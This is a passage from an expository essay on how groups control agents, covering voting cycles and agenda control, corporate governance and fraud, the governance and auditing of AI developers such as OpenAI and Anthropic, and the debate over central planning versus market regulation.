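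Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that this is not unusual. When policies differ along several dimensions, as budgets do, a chair can usually lead a majority from any starting point to almost any other through a series of votes between two options, provided that members vote for the option they prefer each time. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the result to a broader range of preferences. For example, if three people divide a sum of money by majority vote, two of them can always do better by taking from the third, so a majority can overturn any division.

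In 1984 Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast found that members who look ahead can limit what a chair gets if she has to fix the order of votes in advance. In the park example, she could get the market but not the car park. However, Ali and colleagues found that this protection often disappears if she can choose each proposal after seeing the previous result. Suppose there are three rounds of voting. If the committee rejects the library, the chair still has two rounds left, which is enough to get the market. Ana and Cleo prefer the car park to the market, so they vote for the library even though they know it will lead to the car park.

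The chair can do this whenever every policy except her favourite has an alternative that both she and a majority prefer. In the standard model, this is almost always true when policies differ in three or more ways, and also when she can add payments or local spending to her proposals. A deadline also helps her, since other models suggest she has much less power if members can reopen the question indefinitely.

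Real chairs probably have less power than these results suggest. Feld, Grofman and Miller showed that it is much easier to move a vote towards the centre of opinion than away from it, so plausible agendas tend to produce fairly moderate outcomes. That helps a group whose members disagree only mildly, but a chair can still choose among a range of moderate outcomes.

### How often do cycles happen?

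The political scientist William Riker concluded from such results that "the will of the people" is usually an empty phrase. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), he argued that voters can remove officials but can't tell them what to do. In *Democracy Defended* (2003), Mackie re-examined the main historical examples of cycles, including one that Riker used to explain the American Civil War. He concluded that cycles and agenda control are not common, harmful or incurable enough to undermine democracy.

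Data from elections mostly support Mackie. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the Prevalence of Condorcet's Paradox*, studied 253 election polls from 59 countries and found a cycle in at most one. *BallotRank* (2026) found a Condorcet winner in all but two of 538 American ranked-choice elections and in 98.7% of 1,070 Scottish council elections. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) describes one exception, a race in Oakland, California, that Hutchinson won. Head to head, Hutchinson would have beaten Resnick, Resnick would have beaten Manigo, and Manigo would have beaten Hutchinson.

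Outside politics, clear winners are less common. Of 22,309 polls on a free online voting service, 73.6% had a Condorcet winner, though some of the others may have been ties, which are likely in small groups. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers a collection that includes sports results and rankings of cities. One option beat all the others in 86% of cases, and the best option at least tied with each rival in another 8%.

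These figures come from contests with a short list of options. Ingham points out that they are weak evidence about budgets or combinations of tax rates, where the possibilities are practically endless and McKelvey's result should apply. He also thinks Mackie misread some laboratory experiments. Mackie took the committees' stable decisions as evidence against the theory, but a committee can stop voting while most of its members would still prefer something else, and the researchers had deliberately set up preferences with no Condorcet winner.

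Majority voting needn't produce cycles if the options lie along a single line. Suppose three people want tax rates of 20%, 30% and 45%, and each prefers rates closer to their own. Then 30% beats every other rate. Preferences with this shape are called single-peaked, and some theorists hope that discussion can produce them by helping people agree on what the disagreement is about.

In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2012) tested this using deliberative polls, which survey a sample of citizens before and after they discuss an issue. Preferences moved closer to being single-peaked, especially on less prominent issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Greater agreement about what to do did not fully explain the change. Ingham objects that in a similar experiment by Cynthia Farrar and colleagues,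 Condorcet winners already existed before the discussion, so there were no cycles for it to remove. Discussion probably makes cycles less likely, but there is little evidence that it can end an existing one.

### Can a group be responsible for what it does?

If the employees follow their reasons and buy the safety device, the group has made a decision that every member opposed. List and Pettit built on cases like this in *Group Agency* (2011). They argue that some organisations are group agents, meaning that they form judgments and act on them consistently enough for others to treat them as single decision-makers. In their view, the members' attitudes and the group's rules together determine everything the group thinks, so it has no mind independent of its members. But asking the members about a question isn't always enough to work out the group's view on it. List and Pettit conclude that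 group agents are real, and that people can hold these groups responsible if the groups can understand and control the choices they face.

The opposing view is that only individuals act. The sociologist Max Weber treated states and companies as patterns in the actions of particular people. The philosopher Manuel Velasquez argued in 1983 that corporations are not morally responsible for anything, because people carry out every corporate act with their own bodies and intentions. Even the decision to buy the device came from three people who each chose to follow the rule. Blaming the company may also let the guilty people inside it escape.

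Pettit's best-known example suggests that blaming only individuals has the same danger. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. An official inquiry found carelessness at every level of the company. A manslaughter case against the company collapsed in 1990, because the law then required proof that a senior individual was personally guilty. Parliament changed the law in 2007, and British juries can now convict a company if a gross failure in how its senior managers ran it caused a death.

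The case supports treating companies as responsible in addition to their members, though it doesn't settle whether groups literally have beliefs. Punishing one careless sailor leaves the procedures unchanged, while a large fine gives the owners a reason to change them. This argument is harder to apply to a principal. Thomas Hobbes thought that the citizens of a democracy had a will only when they met and voted in an assembly, and were otherwise just a crowd. Most shareholders and citizens never meet, so any collective will they have depends on voting procedures.

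### What a group can do reliably

Groups choose most reliably between two options. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with two options, simple majority rule is the only method that treats voters equally, treats the options equally, never counts a vote against the option it supports, and lets a single changed vote break any tie. A group can also accept or reject a proposal without risking a cycle, because a cycle needs at least three options. It can decide whether to dismiss an agent in the same way, but choosing a successor from several candidates is harder.

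A group can also agree on a single limit. If three landowners want to cap the height of the engineer's wall at 0.7, 0.9 and 1 metre, and each prefers caps closer to their own, they will settle on 0.9. If they try to limit the wall's height, cost and position all at once, they may keep cycling through the same proposals without settling on one.

Specifying a full plan is much harder. In one of Miller's examples, five people vote on three issues, and the winning positions form a package that no voter fully supports. In another, a party takes the majority's side on every issue and still loses the election by three votes to two, because two voters agree with it on everything and the other three each agree with it on only one issue.

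But the power to reject proposals isn't enough. Ana, Ben and Cleo could have voted down each of the chair's proposals, and they still lost their park. They would have done better with a rule that the last vote must be between the final proposal and the park. Only the library could have beaten the park in that vote. The power to dismiss is no better if, as in a country Ingham imagines, every candidate comes from the same privileged class and wants the same policies.

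In *Rule by Multiple Majorities*, Ingham argues that popular control is possible even if there is no single popular will, because several overlapping majorities can control their leaders at the same time. On this view, a group can steer without a complete plan, but its members need ways to make leaders respond to them.

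## How far do shareholders and boards control companies?

Shareholders are better placed than most groups to make their leaders respond to them. Most shareholders want roughly the same thing, which is money, and the law gives them a chain of command that runs through the board of directors and the chief executive to the staff.

| Who holds power | Over whom | What they can do | What gets in the way |
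|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Board | Elect and remove directors, vote on mergers and the choice of auditor, sue, sell their shares | Each owns too little to make much effort worthwhile |
| Board | Chief executive | Appoint, dismiss, set pay, approve or reject big plans, order audits | Most of its information comes from managers |
| Chief executive | Staff | Hire, dismiss, promote, set budgets, give orders | Staff can keep bad news to themselves |

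Some of these powers are weaker than they look. At many American companies, a director with no opponent can win re-election with a single vote. Shareholders can sue, but Kuipers points out that courts presume directors acted in the company's interests, so shareholders have to prove otherwise.

Shareholders can easily sell their shares, but then somebody else owns them and the managers still have the company's money. The economists Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, note that investors in a mutual fund have a stronger power to leave. Any of them can return her shares and take her part of the assets out of the fund, without winning a vote or finding allies.

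Some founders sell shares without giving up control. Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly an eighth of Meta but has about 60% of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each.

### Owners who don't manage

In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means argued that shareholders had largely lost control of big companies. They studied the 200 largest American companies outside banking, which held about half the wealth of all American non-bank companies. At 44% of them, with 58% of the 200 companies' assets, nobody owned enough shares to dominate, so Berle and Means classed them as controlled by their managers. The largest shareholder in the telephone company AT&T owned less than 1% of it.

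Berle and Means mostly inferred who controlled each company from the size of the shareholdings. Their figures show that no single shareholder could have controlled these companies, but they don't show that managers ran them badly or that shareholders couldn't have acted together.

Acting together is hard, though, because whoever does the work gets little of the benefit. Suppose a shareholder owns one ten-thousandth of a company and could raise its value by $1 million by spending $1,000 on investigating its managers. Her shares would gain $100. Shareholders as a group would be better off if somebody investigated, but none of them has a reason to do it.

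Ownership has become more concentrated since then. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst found in *The Specter of the Giant Three* (2019) that three fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, together held an average of 20.5% of each company in the S&P 500 index and cast about a quarter of the votes. Three firms can coordinate much more easily than a million households. But they are also agents who invest other people's savings for a small fee, so they keep only a tiny fraction of any gain from supervising a company well.

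### What control costs

Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) starts from Adam Smith's complaint that company directors, who look after other people's money, can't be expected to watch it as anxiously as partners watch their own. It defines agency costs as the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring the agent, what the agent spends on bonding (guarantees of good behaviour), and the residual loss that remains after both.

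The family that owned a shop in an earlier example lost 20,000 a year because its manager was not perfectly loyal. Suppose the family pays an accountant 4,000 to check the books, and the manager pays 1,000 for an insurance policy that compensates the family if she steals. If this cuts the remaining loss to 10,000, the total, known as agency costs, falls from 20,000 to 15,000. A second accountant who cost 4,000 and recovered another 2,000 would raise the total by 2,000. Sensible owners therefore tolerate some waste, and finding waste in a company is not enough to show that its owners should act on it.

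Jensen and Meckling also explain why managers hire auditors. A founder who owns her whole company pays a full dollar for every dollar she spends on a nicer office. If she sells 90% of the shares, the same dollar costs her ten cents. Investors expect this and will pay less for the shares, so the founder bears the cost of her own expected overspending. She can get a better price by agreeing to an audit first. This discipline weakens after the sale, when an extra dollar on the office costs her only ten cents, unless she needs to raise more money.

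### Why a board can check managers who know more

Fama and Jensen divide a decision into four steps: proposing it (initiation), approving it (ratification), carrying it out (implementation), and measuring the results and handing out rewards (monitoring). They call proposing and carrying out "decision management", and approving and monitoring "decision control". Their main claim is that when the people who run an organisation don't bear most of the financial consequences, the organisation will give management and control of the same decision to different people.

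This arrangement suits large companies because much of the knowledge that matters in them is what Fama and Jensen call specific information, which is detailed and hard to pass on. The people who have it can propose and carry out plans without first teaching it to the board. The directors need to understand enough to question a plan and to recognise later whether it worked. Suppose managers ask for $100 million to build a plant and predict that it will earn $15 million a year. Directors who could never design the plant can still see, three years later, that it earns $6 million. The board can judge managers against their own forecasts, so managers who exaggerate to win approval also raise the standard they have to meet.

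Directors can also learn from managers, who do understand the work and easily find out a lot about one another by working together. Fama and Jensen expect a good board to include several managers, so that it hears more than the chief executive's version. They say only the board should be able to dismiss these managers, to protect them from reprisals. Outside directors settle disagreements among the managers and set their pay. Most have senior jobs elsewhere, so in theory they would lose more from a reputation for poor supervision than they would gain by going along with the managers.

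Fama and Jensen predict that when a few people both manage and control decisions, as in a family firm, those people will own most of the business. Large law and accounting partnerships fall in between. The partners own the firm and know the work, but there are too many of them to approve every decision, so they delegate approval to a committee of partners and have no outside directors.

The theory explains a lot, but the evidence for it is mainly that these arrangements are common and have survived competition. An arrangement can survive just because its rivals are worse. Companies also have boards because the law requires them, so the partnerships' voluntary committees are better evidence than company boards.

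Fama and Jensen were also not very worried about managers nominating the outside directors, because they thought a hostile buyer could always bypass the board and appeal directly to shareholders. But boards soon found ways to resist, so the threat of a takeover depends partly on the people it is meant to discipline. Kuipers describes two decisions by Delaware's supreme court, whose rulings govern many large American companies. In 1985 it let boards fight a takeover if the bid threatened the company and the response was reasonable. A year later it ruled that once a sale is inevitable, the board must get shareholders the best price.

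Miriam Schwartz-Ziv and Michael Weisbach read the board minutes of 11 Israeli companies, all partly owned by the state, for *What Do Boards Really Do?* (2013). The boards received only one option on 99% of the issues they discussed, and they disagreed with the chief executive about 3% of the time. Managers may be avoiding proposals that the board would reject, in which case the threat of rejection is working. But like the committee that lost its park, a board that sees one option at a time can't approve a better plan that nobody shows it.

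### Rewarding luck and punishing it

Boards can get pay roughly right without much knowledge of the business if they follow the informativeness principle and ignore luck they can measure, as the landowner did with rainfall. In *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?* (2001), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan tested whether boards do this. Oil company chief executives have little influence over the world price of oil, so they looked at how chief executives' pay at 51 large American oil companies responded when the oil price changed the companies' results between 1977 and 1994. In other samples, they used exchange rates and average industry performance as measures of luck.

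Executives' pay rose about as much for a dollar their company gained through luck as for any other dollar it gained. Each additional large shareholder on the board reduced pay for luck by 23 to 33%, which suggests that weak supervision was part of the cause. There may also be an innocent explanation, since an experienced oil executive is worth more to rival companies during a boom. However, *Asymmetric Benchmarking in Compensation* (2006), by Gerald Garvey and Todd Milbourn, later found that bad luck reduced executives' pay by 25 to 45% less than good luck raised it, which this explanation does not easily account for.

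Boards are more likely to dismiss their chief executives when the whole industry does badly. For *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation* (2015), Dirk Jenter and Fadi Kanaan collected 3,365 changes of chief executive between 1993 and 2009 and separated dismissals from ordinary departures. A board was twice as likely to dismiss its chief executive when its industry's performance was at the 10th percentile as when it was at the 90th.

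A board that served its chief executive would hardly sack him because the whole industry was doing badly. Such dismissals look more like decisions by directors who can't tell skill from luck, or who feel they must be seen to act. A downturn may also expose weaknesses that a boom had hidden, in which case some of these dismissals were sensible.

Boards dismiss only a few percent of chief executives each year. In *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (2010), Lucian Taylor estimated that boards behave as if replacing a chief executive costs shareholders at least $200 million. He attributed most of this apparent cost to executives' hold over their boards, and calculated that shareholder value would rise by 3% if boards were not so reluctant to fire them. The 3% figure comes from a model and could be well off, but it suggests that shareholders lose a large amount of money, though a modest share of what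 companies are worth, because boards don't fully act in their interests.

### How much fraud gets through?

A board that judges managers by their results has to be able to trust the figures. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales tried to estimate how often those figures can't be trusted. They couldn't count undetected frauds directly, so they used the 2002 collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms. Its clients had to find new auditors and drew extra attention from investors and the press. If those clients had been about as honest as other companies, any extra fraud found among them shows how much usually stays hidden.

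The three economists concluded that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times, and that about 10% of large listed American companies are committing securities fraud in any given year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 14%. Andersen's clients may have been less honest than most, which would make the estimate too high, but the economists looked for signs of this and found none. Even the extra scrutiny must have missed some frauds, which would make the true share of companies committing fraud higher.

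*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of them, the media 13%, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main financial regulator, 7%. Auditors, whose formal job is to check accounts, exposed fewer frauds than employees who happened to know something. Fama and Jensen were right that colleagues hold valuable information, but much of it reached the public without going through the board.

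### A tiny shareholder beats ExxonMobil

Shareholders can sometimes overcome all these obstacles. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a new investment firm that owned about 0.02% of the oil company ExxonMobil, nominated four candidates for its board. It argued that Exxon had earned poor returns and had no credible plan for a world that used less oil. Exxon's management campaigned hard against the candidates, but BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street each supported at least some of them, and three won seats on the twelve-member board.

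The campaign reportedly cost about $12.5 million, and Engine No. 1's shares were worth about $40 million. To recover its costs from those shares alone, Engine No. 1 would have needed the campaign to raise Exxon's share price by about 31%. It presumably expected to gain in other ways, such as publicity for its later funds. Few small shareholders can hope for that, so such campaigns are possible but unusual.

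The Exxon vote also fits what groups can do reliably, because shareholders only had to choose between candidates, not write an energy strategy. But three directors out of twelve can't dictate a strategy. In 2023 Exxon agreed to pay about $60 billion for Pioneer, a large American oil producer, which was not what the environmentalists who backed the campaign had hoped for. Investors who mainly wanted better returns had less reason to complain. In 2025 the financial regulator's staff let Exxon offer small shareholders a standing instruction to vote as the board recommends, which makes another successful campaign somewhat less likely.

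### Whom does this control serve?

If every link in the chain worked perfectly, the company would do what its shareholders wanted. The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that it should, because an executive is the owners' employee and the owners generally want as much profit as the law and ordinary ethical custom allow. An executive who spends their money on a social cause is in effect taxing them without having been elected. Shareholders who care about the cause can give it their own money.

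Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales accept that executives should serve the owners, but not that this means maximizing profit. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), they argue that Friedman's division of labour works only if shareholders can undo the harm as cheaply as the company could have avoided it. Suppose a company can save $100 by dumping waste that does its neighbours $150 of damage. Even if the shareholders gave the neighbours the whole $100, the neighbours would still be $50 worse off, so it would have been better not to dump the waste.

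Hart and Zingales therefore want shareholders to vote on such questions. A shareholder with 1% of this company loses $1 if it stops dumping. Other people gain $51 in total, because the neighbours avoid $150 of damage and the other shareholders lose $99. She should vote against dumping if she cares about other people's money even 2% as much as her own. That threshold is lower for shareholders with smaller holdings.

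A takeover can lead the same shareholder to accept dumping she opposes. Suppose a buyer who plans to start dumping offers her an extra dollar for her shares. Her decision will almost certainly not determine whether the bid succeeds, so refusing would cost her a dollar and probably save nobody. If everyone reasons like this, the dumping goes ahead even though most shareholders oppose it. Hart and Zingales call this tendency "amoral drift". It is a problem for Fama and Jensen, who treat takeovers as the last defence against disloyal managers.

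Kuipers concludes that American law lets companies consider employees, customers or the climate if they can justify doing so by shareholders' long-term interests. This is more freedom than people often suppose. He also cites two rulings that put shareholders first. In *Dodge v. Ford* (1919), a Michigan court held that a company exists primarily for its stockholders' profit, and in 2010 a court ruled against directors of the website Craigslist who had put its culture ahead of shareholder value.

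A company's neighbours have no vote under Friedman's theory or Hart and Zingales's. Friedman would have the company protect them only as far as the law requires, while Hart and Zingales would also have it act on any concern its shareholders feel for them. In the United States, the richest tenth of households own close to nine tenths of all shares, so a shareholder vote is a poor substitute for a public vote.

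Jensen and Meckling would say that it is misleading to ask whether a company has a social responsibility, because a company isn't an individual. They describe it as a legal fiction that links many contracts among people, and think it behaves like a market. This is close to the opposite of List and Pettit's view that some organisations are agents in their own right. But Jensen and Meckling's view makes the neighbours' position clearer, since the neighbours are the people without a contract.

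Better governance may not protect the people a company harms. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (2017), Roy Shapira and Luigi Zingales examined the chemical company DuPont, which for decades released a toxic chemical used in making Teflon. Based on internal documents from later trials, they rejected the explanations that DuPont was ignorant of the danger or badly governed. Given a reasonable guess at the chance of being caught, polluting was the more profitable choice, even though preventing it would have cost less than the harm to people's health. A more loyal chief executive or a more alert board, acting for shareholders, would have had no reason to choose differently. Liability and regulation failed partly because DuPont had most of the information about what it was releasing.

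### AI developers as a test

Two leading AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, set out to protect outsiders by weakening shareholders' control. In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and had a duty to its mission of benefiting humanity. On 17 November that year the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

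A law firm's review later concluded that the board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The board could not use that authority without losing nearly all the company's staff, many of whom were hoping to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. The board's power depended on the employees' goodwill, so it did not meet Pettit's requirement that influence be unconditioned.

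In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of people it affects. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove the directors. Under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, a safety committee at the Foundation can stop a release. This formally separates approval from management clearly, but nearly all the same people sat on both boards when the arrangement began. In Delaware only shareholders, and not the other people affected, can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance these interests.

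Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is also a public benefit corporation. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has a few trustees, who have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. They hold special shares that let them elect some of the directors, and the company designed this power to grow in stages to a majority of the board. By mid-2025 the trustees had chosen at least two directors, including Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

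The Trust may soon face more pressure. According to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*, Anthropic registered in November 2026 to sell shares to the public, and almost a third of its filing concerned risks its models could pose. Investors who buy shares after reading the filing will know about those risks, but they will still want a return.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (which owns the developer xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists four layers: controls that monitor models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from both. CNA's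 *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and to aim for a first committee meeting by then.

Inside each company, the accord is close to what Fama and Jensen would recommend, because people who did not build a model also check it. It does much less for outsiders. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Companies face no legal penalty for ignoring it, and Crowell & Moring says the signatories' plan to meet and set standards together may raise problems under competition law.

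Who chooses and pays the auditor matters a great deal. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories cut their pollution. The accord includes none of these safeguards.

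Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory. Its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July 2026. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) explains that its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028 they must publish a safety framework and pay an independent auditor to check each year that they follow it, which no other state requires. The law also sets standards for auditors' expertise and freedom from financial conflicts, according to EIN Presswire's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

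The developer still chooses its auditor and writes much of the framework, so an audit can confirm that a company keeps its promises even if those promises are inadequate. TechNet, an industry group, objected instead that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments without national standards, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, which passed the House 110 to 0.

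Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so private citizens can't sue under it. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company with these duties, that is 0.2% and 0.6% of a year's revenue, so the fines alone will deter very little. Publicity may deter more, since the company must publish a redacted summary of each audit. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) describes a provision that requires large developers to set up anonymous channels for staff to report problems and forbids retaliation. This may be the most useful part of the law, given how many frauds employees expose.

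Congress could still override the audits before they start. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas, including third-party auditing. In November 2026 one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting states keep any law that protects people better than the federal one. Her proposal leaves open who would decide whether a state's law is more protective, a question that Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points to.

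## Can a society steer its markets without running them?

DuPont's neighbours could not count on its board or its shareholders to protect them, so that job fell to the state. A state can control an economy in two ways. It can decide the outcomes itself, with a plan that specifies how much of everything to make, or it can set the rules of trade, including taxes and bans, and let prices determine the outcomes. A planner has to do the market's work, whereas a rule-maker leaves that work to traders but can't be sure the rules will steer them in the right direction.

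### The argument over planning

The economist Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that a socialist state could not plan sensibly. If the state owns every factory and machine, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices. A planner deciding whether to tunnel a railway through a hill or lay a longer track around it could count the steel and labour hours each route would need, but would have no common unit for comparing them.

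Oskar Lange replied in 1936 that a planning board could set the prices itself without knowing how any factory worked. It would announce a price for each good, raise it if there was a shortage and lower it if there was a surplus. Managers of state factories would treat these prices as fixed and expand production until one more unit cost as much to make as it sold for.

Hayek answered with his argument about scattered knowledge. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* argues that Lange and many of his successors mistook this for a problem of transmitting what people know. Faster communication would solve that problem. But a shopkeeper may not know what she would pay for a second oven, and so cannot report it, until she has to decide whether to buy one.

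Lange was still confident in the 1960s, when he wrote in *The Computer and the Market* that a computer could now solve the economy's equations in less than a second.

### How long would the calculation take?

The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, estimated how long it would really take. He considered a linear programme, a method that the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich pioneered in the 1930s. The planner gives each good a weight and looks for the quantities that produce the largest weighted total without using more labour, materials or machine time than the country has. With the best general methods, the number of steps is proportional to:

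(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε)

Here n is the number of quantities to choose, m is the number of limits on them, and ε is the error the planner will tolerate. If m grows in proportion to n, the work grows as n to the power of 3.5. A problem a thousand times larger therefore takes about 32 billion times as long.

The Soviet Union made about 12 million distinct products in 1983. Planners also have to decide where each product goes, because a winter coat in Moscow is no use to somebody in Smolensk. With a thousand locations, there are 12 billion quantities to choose. Shalizi generously assumed that a computer could solve the problem with 12 million quantities in one second. The problem with 12 billion would then take 32 billion seconds, or about a thousand years.

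A rougher plan would hardly help, since raising the tolerated error from one part in a million to one in ten thousand cuts the work by only a third. Calculating only the prices, as Lange might have wished, wouldn't help either, because no known method makes that easier than calculating the whole plan.

The thousand-year estimate is the part of the argument least likely to last. The formula gives an upper limit for any problem of that size, and a real economy might have features that make it easier. Methods also improve. The mathematician Martin Grötschel found that a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. The same improvement again would cut the thousand years to about 12 minutes. In *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), a reply to his critics, Shalizi agrees that the obstacle is scale, not principle.

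Planning has other difficulties that a faster computer would not solve. A linear programme assumes that the ten-thousandth nappy costs as much to make as the first, but a flight to Novosibirsk costs almost as much half empty as full. No general method handles such fixed costs well on a large scale. Factory managers also lie to planners about what they can produce, and no algorithm corrects for that.

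### Agreeing on what to maximise

Before the computer can start, somebody has to choose the weights, which determine how many towels the country should give up for one more lab coat. Kantorovich assumed that planners already knew the proportions they wanted, such as three nappies to every towel, but somebody still has to choose those proportions. Shalizi treats this as a separate obstacle, and it is the harder one to dismiss. A parliament that spent one second on each of 12 million products would need 139 days without a break, even if nobody disagreed.

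Citizens disagree, and a group finds it much easier to agree on a single limit than on a detailed plan. If they voted on a summary and let officials fill in the rest, the officials would be choosing whose wants matter more with each detail. A dictator would not solve the problem, since no one person has real preferences about 12 million products either.

A company can plan because it has a simple aim, profit, and because its sales show whether customers want what it made. A whole economy can't aim to profit from itself. Its planners would also need a way to learn when people disliked the results, and Shalizi knows of no proposed alternative that provides this feedback as well as a market does. But he points out that a government intervening in an existing market doesn't have to calculate a plan for the whole economy.

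### Does AI revive the case for planning?

AI could weaken Hayek's argument by making scattered knowledge easier to collect and use. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) raised this possibility, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) modeled it in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, using Grossman and Hart's theory of ownership.

Suppose a chain has 100 cafés. If only the local manager can know what her customers like, she should own the café, because she will then work harder to find out. But if AI can record what she knows and send it to headquarters, the chain might do better to own every café and coordinate them. In the model, central ownership is sure to be better if:

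λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)]

N is the number of cafés and K is the number headquarters can handle at once. λ is how many times as valuable a manager's effort becomes when headquarters coordinates her café with the others. α is the share of her effort's uncoordinated value that she could secure on her own. If α is 0.2 and headquarters can handle only 25 of 100 cafés, coordination has to make effort about 4.8 times as valuable. If AI lets headquarters handle all 100, the figure falls to 1.2.

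Some companies moved in this direction long before modern AI. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to head office by satellite from 1987. The four largest companies' share of American retail sales has risen from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%.

These examples support a prediction about larger companies better than one about planned economies. Walmart decides what goes on its shelves, but it buys from suppliers at market prices and loses customers to rivals when it gets things wrong. Goldfarb, replying to the paper in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, doubts that a model of headquarters and managers supports conclusions about socialism. He also thinks AI could have the opposite effect on firms. Headquarters has expertise too, in marketing and supply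 chains for example, and a café owner with good AI might no longer need a franchise to get it.

AI could also add to the planner's work. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that machines may create more situations for other machines to anticipate. If every firm uses AI to invent products and change its prices by the hour, a planner with the same AI has far more to track. Zou concludes in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem* that AI strengthens certain forms of planning but that Hayek's argument still holds.

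People may also stop producing the knowledge that a planner needs. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* models people who add to their community's general knowledge as a by-product of solving their own problems. In the model, they make less effort when AI tells them what to do. A central planner might have the same effect, since shopkeepers who no longer decide what to stock have little reason to study their customers. However good the AI is, somebody also still has to tell it how much goods are worth relative to each other, such as how many towels a lab coat is worth.

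### Making the price include the harm

Instead of planning, a society can change traders' incentives. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing activities that harm outsiders, so that whoever causes the harm pays for it.

Suppose each tonne of smoke from a smelter does $50 of damage in the next valley, and the government charges $50 a tonne. Three smelters emit 100 tonnes each. The first can avoid a tonne of smoke for $20 by buying cleaner ore, and the second for $40 by fitting filters. The third would have to rebuild its furnace, at $90 a tonne. The first two stop polluting, at a total cost of $6,000, and the third pays the tax. Ordering all three to cut their smoke by two thirds would prevent the same 200 tonnes at a cost of $10,000.

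The officials need to know how much harm the smoke does and how much of it leaves each chimney, but nothing about ore, filters or furnaces. The third smelter will also save money if it finds any way to cut its smoke for less than $50 a tonne, including one nobody has thought of yet. The landowner's cap on the height of her engineer's wall, by contrast, worked only for methods she already knew about.

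But a tax encourages any way of reducing what officials measure, including bad ones. After the Clean Air Act of 1970, American regulators checked air quality near the ground, and many power stations complied by building taller chimneys. The sulphur came down as acid rain hundreds of miles away.

### Should the government set a price or a quantity?

Instead of taxing smoke, the government could limit the amount. The economist Martin Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, showed that a regulator who knew everything would get the same result either way. She could order the right amount of clean air, or announce the price at which companies would choose to supply it. The choice matters only because she is unsure what cleaning the air will cost. Weitzman measured the advantage of setting a price as:

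Δ = σ²(B″ + C″)/(2C″²)

- Δ is the average gain to society from setting a price instead of a quantity. If it is negative, setting a quantity is better.
- σ² is the average squared error in the regulator's estimate of marginal cost, which is the cost of one more unit of clean-up.
- C″ is how much marginal cost rises with each extra unit.
- B″ is how much marginal benefit, the value of one more unit, changes with each extra unit. It is negative, because the cleaner the air already is, the less people gain from making it cleaner still.

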